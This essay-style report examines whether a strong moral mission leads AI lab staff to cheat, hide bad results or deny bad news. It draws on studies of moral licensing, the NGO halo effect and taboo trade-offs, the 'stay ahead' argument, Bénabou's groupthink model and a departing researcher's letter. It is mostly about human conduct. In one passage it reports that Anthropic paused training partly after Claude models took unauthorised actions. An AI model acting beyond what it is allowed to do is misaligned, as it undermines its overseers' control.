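Burbano and Chiles think the disagreement, if real, depends on who gets the credit for the donation. A donation on workers' behalf lets them feel they have done good themselves, whereas a donation by the firm only makes the firm look good. In support of this, workers who said they often volunteered or gave to charity were 3 percentage points more likely to skip a form and 4 points more likely to claim a false bonus. About half of the workers answered the same questions four months later, for what looked like a different employer, and the pattern held. But Burbano and Chiles acknowledge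 that people who lie to an employer may also exaggerate their charity work.

The workers also faced different risks. List and Momeni had approved everyone's work in advance, while Burbano and Chiles's workers could still worry about losing their pay and their good rating. The lies also differed, because judging whether a crumpled page of German is readable leaves more room for doubt than saying whether a form has been filled in. A charitable message might make people more lenient with themselves in a doubtful case but more ashamed of a plain lie. This is a guess, since neither team varied how clear-cut the lie was.

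The two cases also differ in whether the work itself served the cause, and this difference matters more for AI labs. UNICEF's money had nothing to do with the German books, so a worker who skipped a page took nothing away from a child's education. The eyewear company could give away glasses only if it sold some, so useful market research served the cause. AI labs claim that their research is itself the good deed. A researcher who believes this would damage the cause by secretly doing poor work, which should make cheating the lab less attractive.

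### The wider evidence on moral licensing

Monin and Miller popularised the study of moral licensing with a set of experiments in 2001. In one, participants chose the best of five job applicants. The outstanding applicant was a white woman, a Black man or a white man, depending on the group. Participants then said whether a different job would better suit one sex or one ethnicity. Those who had been able to choose the woman or the Black man were more willing to say that the second job suited a man or a white person. Monin and Miller proposed that the first choice had given these participants a credential as unprejudiced people, so they worried less about how the second would look.

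*Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated this experiment with 932 Americans and found no consistent effect. In the scenario about ethnicity, the difference was close to zero. In the scenario about gender, participants who could have chosen the woman were *less* likely to favour a man afterwards. Other teams have also failed to reproduce well-known results, including the finding that buying environmentally friendly products makes people more likely to cheat.

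Hundreds of articles had made the effect look much more secure than this, partly because experiments that find an effect are more likely to be published than experiments that don't (publication bias). *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and found an average effect of 0.21 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small. The average was 0.26 in published work and 0.02 in unpublished work, and about zero overall after correction for publication bias. Xiao and colleagues describe an earlier analysis in which one method of correction gave 0.18 and another gave −0.05.

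The one exception was when participants knew that somebody could see what they did. The corrected effect was then medium-sized, at 0.51. Rotella and colleagues conclude that licensing is mainly about reputation. If others already think well of you, a small lapse does you little harm, but an anonymous person online has no reputation to protect them. This would explain why so many online replications have failed. However, the estimate comes from only 11 comparisons involving 546 people, and plausible values range from 0 to 0.79.

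If the explanation is right, some attempts to settle the question will miss the effect. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, 2024) describes a mass replication in which 22 doctoral students in a Berkeley seminar searched 224 articles for suitable experiments and found about 110. They kept only those they could run online, where Rotella and colleagues would expect little or no licensing.

List and Momeni's result fits badly with this account, because their workers were anonymous, remote and apparently unobserved. The result might be a false positive, or the message might have affected workers in some way other than licensing. Rotella and colleagues' analysis can't rule out licensing in this case, because it excluded experiments in which people take licence from someone else's good deeds, and an employer's donation is at least partly someone else's good deed. Still, one significant result is weak evidence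 in a field where so many have failed to replicate.

Yam, Klotz and colleagues studied employees in China and the United States who did extra favours for co-workers or the company. According to Chicago Booth, those who did so because of outside pressure, such as fear of criticism, came to feel entitled to something in return and later reported committing more petty misconduct, such as taking things from the office. Entitlement did not rise among those without such pressure. If something similar happens in labs, staff who give up weekends because everyone expects it would be a bigger concern than those who do so out of a sense of calling.

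### Misconduct on the organisation's behalf

In all these experiments, the employer was the victim of the cheating. Employees who believe in their organisation are more likely to be tempted to protect it dishonestly than to cheat it. They might hide a fault from a regulator, exaggerate a result to a customer or destroy an embarrassing document.

In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) surveyed employees about whether they would, for example, misrepresent the truth to make their organisation look good. They also measured organisational identification, the degree to which people define themselves by their membership of an organisation. Among employees who believed firmly in returning favours, those who identified more strongly with their organisation tended to be more likely to say they would do such things. The researchers suggested that these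 employees might expect the organisation to reward them later, so their motive was not necessarily selfless.

*Relaxing Moral Reasoning to Win* (Chen, Chen and Sheldon, 2016) found that employees in China and the United States who identified strongly with their organisation were more willing to act unethically for it and readier to find reasons why the usual moral rules didn't apply. The pattern was stronger when they saw their industry as highly competitive. One of the three studies was an experiment with imagined situations, which gives some evidence about cause and effect. The other two relied on people's accounts of their own conduct, and people who admit to lying for their employer may differ from those who lie but don't admit it.

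These results are consistent with Burbano and Chiles's. They expected workers who share an employer's values to be less likely to harm it, and deliberately left out misconduct that might help it. The same loyalty could discourage the first kind of misconduct and encourage the second. An engineer who would never fake a test result for their own convenience might leave a bad result out of a public report because it would hurt the lab. An organisation that looks only for fraud against itself would see no problem with this engineer.

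A good cause may make such lies easier even for people with no loyalty to anyone. In *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (2026), a preregistered experiment by Hungarian researchers, participants cheated more readily when a charity also benefited at no cost to them. This had a larger effect than having a dishonest partner. The benefit to charity came with the cheating and served as an excuse for it, whereas in moral licensing an earlier good deed makes up for a bad one. People who are mainly helping themselves can use the same excuse. A researcher with shares in a lab can sincerely say that hiding a problem protects the mission, even though it also protects the share price.

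Identification also leads people to help colleagues and stay through difficult periods, but it matters what they identify with. Someone loyal to a particular lab might bury a bad result, while someone loyal to the goal of safe AI might be the first to publish it. The surveys by Umphress and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues measured attachment to an organisation, so they provide evidence about loyalty to the lab but little about loyalty to the goal. Mission language that treats the lab's success and the public good as the same thing makes it harder for employees to notice when they have to choose between them.

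### The NGO halo effect

Scandals at charities have led researchers to ask whether belief in an organisation's goodness can itself cause wrongdoing. Isabel de Bruin Cardoso and colleagues call this the NGO halo effect, after the non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that they study. They propose that it works through three mechanisms:

- **Moral justification** means excusing bad conduct because it serves the mission. A fundraiser might double the number of children that a programme has fed, on the grounds that the extra donations will feed more.
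- **Moral superiority** means that people think their goodness puts them above ordinary rules. An aid worker who has spent ten years in hard places for low pay might use the charity's car for private trips and resent anyone who asks about it.
- **Moral naivety** means assuming that people who work for a good cause won't do wrong. A charity might let one trusted bookkeeper both approve and make payments, and find out years later that money is missing.

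*How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior* (2023) reports on 34 interviews with NGO staff and volunteers. The interviewees described 151 cases of unethical behaviour, which the researchers sorted into 17 types. The researchers linked 92% of the cases to the halo effect, attributing 22% to moral justification, 25% to moral superiority and 45% to moral naivety.

Moral naivety is unusual on this list because the wrongdoer doesn't need to make any excuse. A bookkeeper with no interest in the mission may steal for the usual reasons, while everyone else's belief in the mission keeps them from checking. If the classification is roughly right, almost half of the cases had more to do with missing supervision than with people justifying their own misconduct, and lectures on personal integrity would do little to prevent them.

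The percentages are much less reliable than the descriptions. The cases are those that 34 interviewees knew about, remembered and chose to mention, so they can't show how often each kind of misconduct occurs. Interviewees may also be guessing when they explain a colleague's motives. For instance, a volunteer could see someone break a rule without knowing whether that person felt superior, was tired or had never read the rule.

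The study also included no interviews at ordinary companies for comparison. Some bookkeepers in such companies steal from employers who trust them, and some salespeople feel that their results put them above the rules. The study therefore cannot show whether the three mechanisms are specific to organisations with a moral purpose, or whether these organisations simply describe common failings in moral terms.

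Finally, the people who proposed the theory also sorted the cases. The 92% fit could mean that the theory is very good, or that its categories are broad enough to fit almost any case. A fairer test would mix cases from charities and companies, remove details that reveal which are which, and have people who don't know the theory classify them. If the three mechanisms appeared as often in companies as in charities, the halo would explain very little.

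### What to look for in an AI lab

Moral licensing is the least convincing of these explanations for a lab. The effect is close to zero in most experiments once researchers correct for publication bias, and lab staff who cheated would be harming their own cause. The version based on reputation is more plausible, because colleagues at a lab know one another's work. A researcher famous for finding safety problems might skip a required test and face less criticism than a newcomer would. A lab could test this by asking reviewers to judge descriptions of the same lapse, randomly varying the record of the person responsible. If reviewers were more lenient when that person had a better safety record, it would show that such a reputation can protect researchers from criticism, but not that they take advantage of it.

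Misconduct on a lab's behalf is more likely because labs have employees who identify strongly with them, face intense competition, and hold a great deal of information that outsiders can't check. An outside evaluator with access to internal test records could compare them with what the lab publishes. Careless mistakes should sometimes make a model look better and sometimes worse, so if nearly all the discrepancies make it look better, somebody is probably choosing what to leave out.

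Such a pattern still wouldn't show that the mission was responsible, because companies without a moral mission also have reasons to hide bad results. To test the mission's effect, a lab could remind a random half of its staff of the mission, then give everyone the same mock test results and ask each person to write a public summary. Outsiders who didn't know who had been reminded would count the bad results each summary left out. More omissions after the reminder would be direct evidence that mission language encourages concealment. Fewer would suggest that it reminds people why honesty matters, which Burbano and Chiles's results make a real possibility.

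Moral naivety is plausible because it doesn't require anyone to have bad motives. Anthropic asks its staff to assume good intentions when they disagree. That is sensible in an argument about research, but a poor principle for deciding who may copy a model's weights, the files that contain everything it has learned. A lab that believes it has hired unusually conscientious people may feel less need to have a second person approve the copying.

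A lab could fairly easily detect whether trust in respected colleagues was weakening its safety checks. It could plant harmless, equally difficult errors in safety reports, put a respected colleague's name on some reports and an outside contractor's on others, and count how many errors the reviewers catch. It would have to tell the reviewers afterwards. If they caught fewer errors under the colleague's name, trust would be weakening the checks. Programmers everywhere tend to trust colleagues with a good record, so running the same test in an ordinary software company would show whether the lab's mission contributed to the effect.

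## How very large stakes are used to justify exceptions

People who believe in a cause can argue openly for breaking a rule by pointing out how much depends on the goal, whereas an engineer who leaves a bad result out of a public report usually hopes that nobody will notice. Sometimes the argument is right. For example, an ambulance driver should go through a red light if the patient might otherwise die. But the argument gets stronger as the stakes grow, so someone who thinks the future of humanity is at stake could use it against almost any rule.

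### Experiments on forbidden trade-offs

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes three kinds of trade-off. A taboo trade-off weighs a sacred value against something ordinary, such as money. A tragic trade-off is a choice between two sacred values, such as the lives of two children. A routine trade-off involves only ordinary goods, such as money and a house.

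In their first experiment, students from campus political groups judged a list of deals. Some were routine, such as buying food or hiring a cleaner. The taboo ones involved buying votes, human organs or the right to adopt an orphan. The researchers scored moral outrage from 1 to 7, combining the students' anger, their harsh opinions of anyone who would allow the deal and their wish to avoid such people. The taboo deals averaged 4.48 and the routine ones 2.68. Outrage differed between political groups, and libertarians hardly minded either kind of deal.

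The second experiment tested whether people object to someone merely thinking about a taboo trade-off. Its 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital manager. In some versions, Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny, or use the money for equipment and salaries. In others, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and took a long time. The figures below are the average outrage at each version.

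| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny instead of spending $1 million on the hospital | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Spent $1 million on the hospital instead of saving Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Saved Johnny instead of the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Saved the other boy instead of Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

When Robert chose Johnny over the money, participants were much angrier at him if he had thought about it for a long time, even though he had done what they wanted. They were also more inclined to say that he should lose his job or that they would end a friendship with him. But when he had to choose which of two boys would get the only liver, thinking for a long time made him look better, whichever boy he saved.

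Tetlock and colleagues explain this by saying that just making some comparisons damages the relationship being compared. A father who spends an evening working out how much money he would take for his daughter has failed her, even if he turns the money down.

Participants were responding to a questionnaire about a fictional manager, Robert, and the researchers warn that people's real choices may not match what they say about sacred values. Real hospitals also have to work within budgets. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) found that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. Participants might have accepted Robert's decision to keep the $1 million if he had said that the new equipment would save other children.

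### Either the goal or the rule can be sacred

The experiments suggest that if the lab's staff hold its goal sacred, they may resent the engineer just for asking for two more weeks to look into a fault before a launch, even if the launch goes ahead on time.

If staff hold safety sacred, a product manager who asks how much the two weeks will cost may face the same resentment. This protects safety tests, but a lab has a limited number of testers, so somebody needs to ask which tests are worth running. If people are ashamed to ask, the lab may keep useless tests for years, or staff may skip them without telling anyone.

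When both the goal and safety are sacred, how people describe a choice between them affects what kind of trade-off it appears to be. A manager who says "we need the revenue" is proposing a taboo trade-off. If the same manager says instead that waiting would let a careless rival get there first, and that people could die as a result, the trade-off looks tragic, with lives on both sides, even though the launch and the fault haven't changed.

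Colleagues may then admire the manager for agonising over the decision. Participants gave Robert credit for deliberating at length whichever boy he saved, so visible anguish is poor evidence that someone has chosen well. The participants were not AI researchers, so applying this to AI labs is a prediction. A lab could check it by showing staff the same request to skip a test, telling half of them that the reason is revenue and the others that it is competition from a careless rival.

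### The argument for staying ahead

The most important argument of this kind in AI says that a responsible developer has to stay ahead because its rivals would do worse. It has five premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not any particular company builds it.
2. How dangerous it is will depend on who builds it and how.
3. If the responsible developer dropped out, less careful ones would take its place.
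4. A responsible developer can do more good from the front of the field than from behind.
5. That good outweighs the harm it does by speeding everyone up.

If all five are true, a responsible developer should try to stay at or near the front. Anthropic has defended this reasoning in more detail than any other lab. Business Today (2026) reports that Anthropic asserts the first premise in *Claude's Constitution* and concludes there that developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends the second by arguing that building AI is unlike rolling dice because developers can change the odds of disaster, for example by training a model carefully or holding it back when something looks wrong.

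The third premise appears in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a published safety framework that sets out which risks trigger which precautions. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful companies would decide how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones could no longer keep up their safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet. In a later version, it kept the argument and said that it could not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone.

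For the fourth premise, Amodei relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and getting competitors to copy them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. The spread of safety frameworks provides some outside support. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted something similar. This shows that a practice can spread, but not how much the other companies' frameworks improved safety.

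The fifth premise is the hardest to defend. Amodei concedes there is "a real tension", because a leader has more influence over others but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and that the company can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be without Anthropic. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

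Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog about AI, disputes the fifth premise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that racing to the front leads others to race too, and that this is not worth it if even the best current safety practices are far from adequate. Amodei himself says that a company in second place can still influence the others, though less strongly. This weakens the case for being first, even if being close is worthwhile.

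Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects to assuming that rivals won't agree to slow down. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China were determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume research, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

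### The arithmetic of 80 million lives

Some invented numbers show how much the argument can justify. Suppose that having a responsible lab in the lead cuts the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

8 billion × 0.01 = 80 million.

Almost any internal rule looks trivial when 80 million lives are at stake. Risking those lives to run a two-week test or keep a promise to consult the board would seem absurd.

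Now suppose that the lab's efforts to lead also make its rivals hurry, and that this raises the risk for everyone by 1.5 points. That costs 120 million expected lives, so staying ahead does a net harm of 40 million. If b is the reduction in risk from having a responsible leader and h is the increase from racing, the net number of lives saved is

8 billion × (b − h).

The population makes the result enormous but doesn't determine whether it is positive or negative. That depends on which of two small numbers is bigger. Nobody can measure either number, because a catastrophe like this has never happened and we can't compare our world with one in which the lab doesn't exist.

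The lab therefore has to rely on estimates, usually from people who gain if b looks large and h looks small, since they may keep their salaries, their shares and work they enjoy. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei's second essay on pacing appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. The reasoning can be sincere and still do damage through small errors. If b is really 0.5 points and h is 1 point, leading loses 40 million lives in expectation. Someone who misjudges each number by half a point in the convenient direction will conclude that it saves 40 million.

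Any lab can argue that it should race because its competitors are less careful. If five labs each claim that the other four are less careful, at least four of those claims are false.

Even if leading does more good than harm, it is a mistake to compare one rule with the value of the entire lead, because breaking the rule might protect only a small part of that value. High stakes also increase the value of precautions as well as speed. Suppose the lead would save an expected 80 million lives, and a two-week test has a 0.5% chance of losing it. The expected loss from the test is 400,000 lives. If the test cuts the chance of catastrophe by a hundredth of a percentage point, it saves an expected 800,000 lives, so the lab should run it.

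A lab could still get this calculation wrong, because it would have to guess both how much harm the delay would do and how much the test would help. That is a good reason to set rules before a deadline approaches, and to have exceptions approved by someone who doesn't stand to gain from the result.

### Facebook's growth memo

In June 2016, Andrew Bosworth, a vice president at Facebook, posted an internal memo called "The Ugly". The Next Web's *Top Facebook exec defended data collection in leaked 2016 memo* (2018) reprinted it in full after BuzzFeed obtained it. Bosworth wrote that connecting people might help someone find love or save a person on the brink of suicide, but might also expose someone to fatal bullying or help terrorists organise an attack. He said Facebook would go on connecting people anyway, because anything that connected more people more often was "*de facto* good".

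Bosworth concluded that "all the work we do in growth is justified". He included "questionable" ways of importing people's contacts, wording designed to keep users searchable by their friends, and work Facebook might one day have to do in China. He denied that any of this was for the company's benefit or its share price.

The memo has no calculation like the one about 80 million lives. Bosworth mentioned possible deaths but never asked how many there might be, or whether a particular growth tactic was worth them. He treated connection as the sacred value, so no harm could count against it. He also argued from competition, writing that the products that win are the ones everyone uses, and that growth was the reason employees got to do the great work they had joined to do. A lab that says it must lead to make AI safe is reasoning similarly, because both arguments make the company's success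 a condition for doing good.

Bosworth later disowned the memo, saying that he hadn't agreed with it even when he wrote it, that he had wanted to provoke a debate, and that the debate had improved Facebook's tools (Ortutay, 2018, *Facebook exec disavows his own his provocative memo*). Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said that he and most people at the company had strongly disagreed with it and had "never believed the ends justify the means". He added that connecting people wasn't enough by itself and that Facebook had changed its mission the year before to reflect this.

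Both men made these statements after the leak, during a scandal over a political consultancy's use of Facebook data, so they had strong reason to distance themselves from the memo. But a former employee told BuzzFeed that the memo was one of Bosworth's least popular posts and that some colleagues still held it against him. It is therefore weak evidence of what most of Facebook's staff believed. If anything, the colleagues' anger resembles the reaction to Robert when he chose the hospital's budget over Johnny. The disavowals also leave open whether Facebook gave up the growth tactics, since the company could keep using them while rejecting Bosworth's justification.

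### A letter from a former Anthropic researcher

The best account of this reasoning from inside an AI lab is by a researcher who came to doubt it. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, explains a decision to leave Anthropic after almost two years, by which time Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team. Zarkesh describes the company's founding belief as sincere and its leaders and staff as altruistic, but was no longer confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. (Jacob Coxon had also resigned from the company that autumn, with a harsher public warning that Fortune (2026) covered.)

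Zarkesh thinks altruism makes it easier to justify compromises on safety. If you believe your company will do more good than its rivals, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much it took to get a decision that might make Anthropic fall behind.

According to the letter, Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should do research to make AI more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Eventually, it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself, as desirable. It also gave up some safety policies, including a promise to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

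Each stage could have been a reasonable response to events, since rivals kept advancing and safety researchers may learn more from stronger models. Amodei says that Anthropic's basic theory of how to do good hasn't changed. That is compatible with Zarkesh's history, because the same goal can justify very different actions as the competition changes. For the same reason, outsiders can't predict what the company will do next from its goal alone.

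Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier partly by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead. Zarkesh's most original argument is that this gives the company an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, especially OpenAI and Sam Altman. If OpenAI turned out to be reasonably careful, b in the calculation above would shrink, and Anthropic would find it harder to defend its own speed.

The incentive is also personal. People who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. Zarkesh, who had been proud of the work, found this thought "deeply unsettling". Thinking better of other companies meant feeling worse about one's own actions. Zarkesh recognised the full extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving and talking to hundreds of people outside the company.

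Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI may be justified even if it is also convenient. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter, notes that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, and that Zarkesh accepts that the distrust has historical reasons. The distrust should be judged by whether it would lessen if OpenAI's behaviour improved.

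In Zarkesh's one example, OpenAI had recently published figures on how well its models predict text. Labs normally guard these figures closely, and sharing them could help labs agree on a common pace. Zarkesh saw the publication as a real act of good faith, though OpenAI might also have expected to benefit from a limit based on that measure. According to IT之家, Zarkesh complained that Amodei's essay gave the disclosure only one sentence. This is weak evidence of a closed mind, because Amodei was also calling for labs to coordinate, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had worked together on a letter about pacing.

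### Why dropping out might not help

If Anthropic closed, its rivals would keep going, and many of its researchers would probably join them. Amodei writes that leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the others would soon build models as powerful as Anthropic's. The closure would delay AI development briefly at most, and the world would lose a company that publishes safety research and lobbies for regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's position as a "middle way" between leaving AI to authoritarian powers and building it recklessly fast.

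This is a good argument against quitting, but it is less useful for deciding how hard to race, because a lead of a few months doesn't leave much time for safety work either. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, pressuring OpenAI and Google, and giving Chinese developers strong models to copy. But Zarkesh doesn't ask the company to close. The letter says that Anthropic is in an extraordinary position to influence AI for the better, and that it no longer needs a low opinion of its competitors to justify its existence.

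Anthropic has also made sacrifices, for which Zarkesh gives it "a great deal of credit". It let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. It also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz reports that it did so mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Anthropic said that no security incident prompted the delay. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

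Earlier that autumn, Axios reported that Anthropic had paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This was partly a response to unauthorised actions by its Claude models. Mowshowitz similarly says that, over its history, the company has sometimes done the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes hasn't, and sometimes has had little choice.

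The six-week delay is better evidence than any statement of values, because Anthropic gave up time that its rivals could use. The delay also served Anthropic's own interests, since stolen weights would hurt its business as well as the public, and the account of the delay comes from the company. Still, a lab that regarded its lead as sacred would have refused even to discuss such a delay.

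## How a group comes to share a denial of bad news

Motivated reasoning like Zarkesh's can lead to shared denial, in which all the members of a group discount the same bad news. They might be afraid to speak up, or each might assume that the others know better, but shared denial can also happen without fear or ignorance. In *Groupthink*, the Princeton economist Roland Bénabou (2013) built a mathematical model in which everyone sees the same warning and nobody pressures anyone, yet the whole group may ignore it.

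### A project that may be failing

In the model, several people share a project, and each decides whether to work on it (e = 1) or stop (e = 0). A person's eventual payoff is

θ[αe + (1 − α)ē],

where θ is what the project is worth, e is the person's own effort and ē is the average effort of the others. The number α measures how far people's results depend on their own effort. If α is 1, colleagues make no difference, and if it is 0.5, they account for half of the result.

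Each person who works puts in effort c. Before deciding whether to work, everyone receives the same news about the project. With probability q the news is good and the project is worth θ_H. Otherwise the news is bad and the project is worth only θ_L. People who had heard nothing would work, because the odds are good, but anyone who knew the news was bad would not.

Denial is tempting because people enjoy or suffer now from what they expect later. The weight of these feelings is s. If s is 0.7, looking forward to a gain of 1 is worth 0.7 to a person today, and dreading a loss of 1 costs 0.7. Someone who hears bad news can accept it and stop working, or can play it down, keep hoping and keep working. Playing it down need not be deliberate. A person might simply avoid thinking about a bad test result, or find a reason to doubt the test. (The full model also includes a discount on later payoffs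 and a cost of suppressing the news, which the example below leaves out.)

### Why denial spreads

Suppose that α is 0.5 and a bad project is worth −1, so continuing it does harm. A person who accepts the news and stops can expect 0 if everyone else stops too, but −0.5 if the others carry on. The others' denial makes the same news harder to face, because it now means a loss that the person can't prevent and will dread in the meantime.

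Now suppose that a bad project is still worth +0.4. If the others carry on, someone who stops gets +0.2 from their work, which makes the bad news easier to accept. One person's denial therefore makes other people more likely to deny the bad news when that denial harms them, and less likely when it helps them. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

Another example illustrates when the harmful kind of denial takes over. Suppose a good project is worth 1, the chance of good news is 90%, the effort of working counts as a loss of 0.35, and feelings have a weight of 0.7. The news is bad, the project is worth −1, and everyone else is in denial. Someone who accepts the news will lose 0.5, and dreading that loss subtracts another 0.35 (0.7 × 0.5), for a total of −0.85.

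Someone who joins in the denial loses 0.35 by working and eventually loses another 1, but has hope in the meantime. People in the model know that they tend to play down bad news, so denial only restores the 90% confidence they started with. They expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, and looking forward to that is worth 0.56. The total is −0.79, slightly better than facing the truth.

If the others accept the news, a person who denies it ends up worse off. That person would spend 0.35 on work and lose another 0.5 through it, but would gain at most 0.7 in hope, even if completely convinced that the project was good.

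| | Accept the news | Deny the news |
|---|---|---|
| Others accept it | 0 | −0.15 at best |
| Others deny it | −0.85 | −0.79 |

Two identical groups can therefore respond to the same bad news in opposite ways, one accepting it and the other denying it, and neither response will break down by itself. Everyone in the group that denies the news ends up with −0.79 when they could all have had 0, but nobody gains by being the first to accept it.

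Both outcomes are possible, for some values of s, whenever

(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L).

The right-hand side is the harm that other people's denial does to each member, 0.5 in the example. The left-hand side, 0.2 in the example, is the hope people lose because they know they play down bad news and so can't fully trust good news. If α were 0.9, other people's denial would harm each person by only 0.1, and everyone would face the news.

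### Group morale and groupthink

Ignoring bad news can also be good for a group. Bénabou calls the useful kind of denial group morale and the harmful kind groupthink. Which kind it is depends on whether carrying on still does some good when the news is bad.

When a bad project is worth +0.4, each person's work takes effort worth 0.35 and produces 0.4, so it is worth doing. But the worker gets only 0.2 of that, and colleagues get the rest. Even with the pleasure of looking forward to it, the worker's share is 0.34, which is less than the effort, so someone who knew the truth would stop. Everyone gets 0 if they all stop, but each gains 0.05, before counting the pleasure of hoping, if they all play down the news and carry on. A football team that is two goals down may be in this position, since players who calculated their chances accurately might stop running.

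*The Role of Self-Confidence in Teamwork* (Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto, 2024) offers some experimental support for this. The study used easy and hard quizzes to raise or lower people's confidence before a team task. Overconfident people worked harder and relied less on their teammates' efforts, and their teams earned more. However, the quizzes changed people's confidence in their own ability, not their view of a project that had received bad news.

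Bénabou suggests that the same can-do optimism that helps people start a business becomes dangerous as the organisation grows and takes on ventures that could do serious damage. An AI lab could go through a similar change. While its models can do little, a researcher who ignores discouraging results might waste a few months. If the models become dangerous, ignoring a bad result could harm many people outside the lab.

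### Why denial passes down from leaders

People are most sensitive to denial in those who can hurt them most. If a manager keeps funding a doomed project, fifty employees may lose their jobs, so they have a strong reason to avoid thinking about the manager's mistake. The manager has hardly any reason to copy an employee's denial, because the manager loses very little if one employee works too hard on the project.

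When Bénabou adds this imbalance to the model, attitudes pass down the hierarchy. Employees follow a manager who always faces bad news or always denies it. They influence the manager only when both sides are already partly in denial. Employees deny bad news because they have to live with the manager's decisions, so the manager doesn't have to threaten or even persuade them.

An organisation with a good reporting system could still have this problem, because employees who have talked themselves out of a worry won't report it, however easy the form is to fill in. By the same reasoning, a leader who openly accepts a bad result sets a good example and also makes the result less frightening for everyone else, because they can expect the leader to act on it.

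### Protecting dissent in advance and silencing it later

Before any news arrives, everyone in the example would prefer to belong to the realistic group. When the news is good, members of that group each get 1.35, because they can enjoy the prospect of success without doubting it, while members of the group in denial get 1.21. When the news is bad, the realists get 0 and those in denial get −0.79. With a 90% chance of good news, realism is worth an average of about 1.22 and denial 1.01.

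The members would therefore agree in advance to rules that make bad news hard to suppress, such as protection for whistleblowers or an official devil's advocate. These rules help even if nobody uses them, because members have less reason to suppress news that will probably resurface.

But suppose there are no such rules and the bad news arrived some time ago. The members have done the work, are still 90% confident, and get 0.56 from looking forward to the result. If a colleague now proves that the project is bad, dread worth −0.7 replaces that pleasure. Each member is worse off by 1.26, and they can't take back the work. They have good reason to ignore the colleague or to make sure that nobody else listens, although a year earlier they would have voted to protect this person.

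People should be more willing to listen to a warning that comes before the work starts, since they can still change course. They may all have to change together, though, because anyone who changes alone still suffers from the others' denial. If feelings matter enough (in this example, if s is above about 1.7), people are happier in denial even then, and nobody wants to listen. Bénabou calls this "the curse of Cassandra", after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

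This gives an organisation a reason to set up protection for critics early and to make that protection hard to withdraw. Managers who wait until somebody raises an awkward problem will have to decide how to treat that person when they least want to listen.

### From the model to a mission

Bénabou wrote about firms, governments and financial markets, and applying his model to mission framing is an inference. A mission could make shared denial more likely in two ways.

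A mission could raise s, the weight of hope. A programmer at an accounting firm probably spends little time looking forward to the next version of the software. Someone who expects to help cure cancer may think about it every day, and would lose more by accepting that the project has failed. In the example, the group always faces bad news if s is below about 0.65 and always denies it if s is above 0.85. A fairly small increase in how much people care about the future could therefore change the whole group's behaviour.

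A mission could also lower α, making people's fates depend more on one another. Bénabou mainly has in mind pensions, reputations and skills that are worth little elsewhere, but notes that altruism and a shared identity have the same mathematical effect. Someone whose identity is tied to a lab is hurt by its failures even without owning shares. Researchers at AI labs can easily find other jobs, which ought to make denial less tempting. But they can't escape a catastrophe by changing employer, and anyone who thinks AI could kill everyone has a stake in what all the labs do.

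Believing that the work is dangerous could make a group either less or more likely to deny bad news. If a bad project in the example were worth −1.8 instead of −1, denial would no longer be stable, because each person would lose too much by carrying on. Sufficiently bad news can therefore end a group's denial. But Bénabou also finds that when people's fates are more closely tied, worse news can drive a realistic group into denial. Taking catastrophe seriously therefore does not guarantee that a lab's staff will face facts.

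### Experiments on motivated belief

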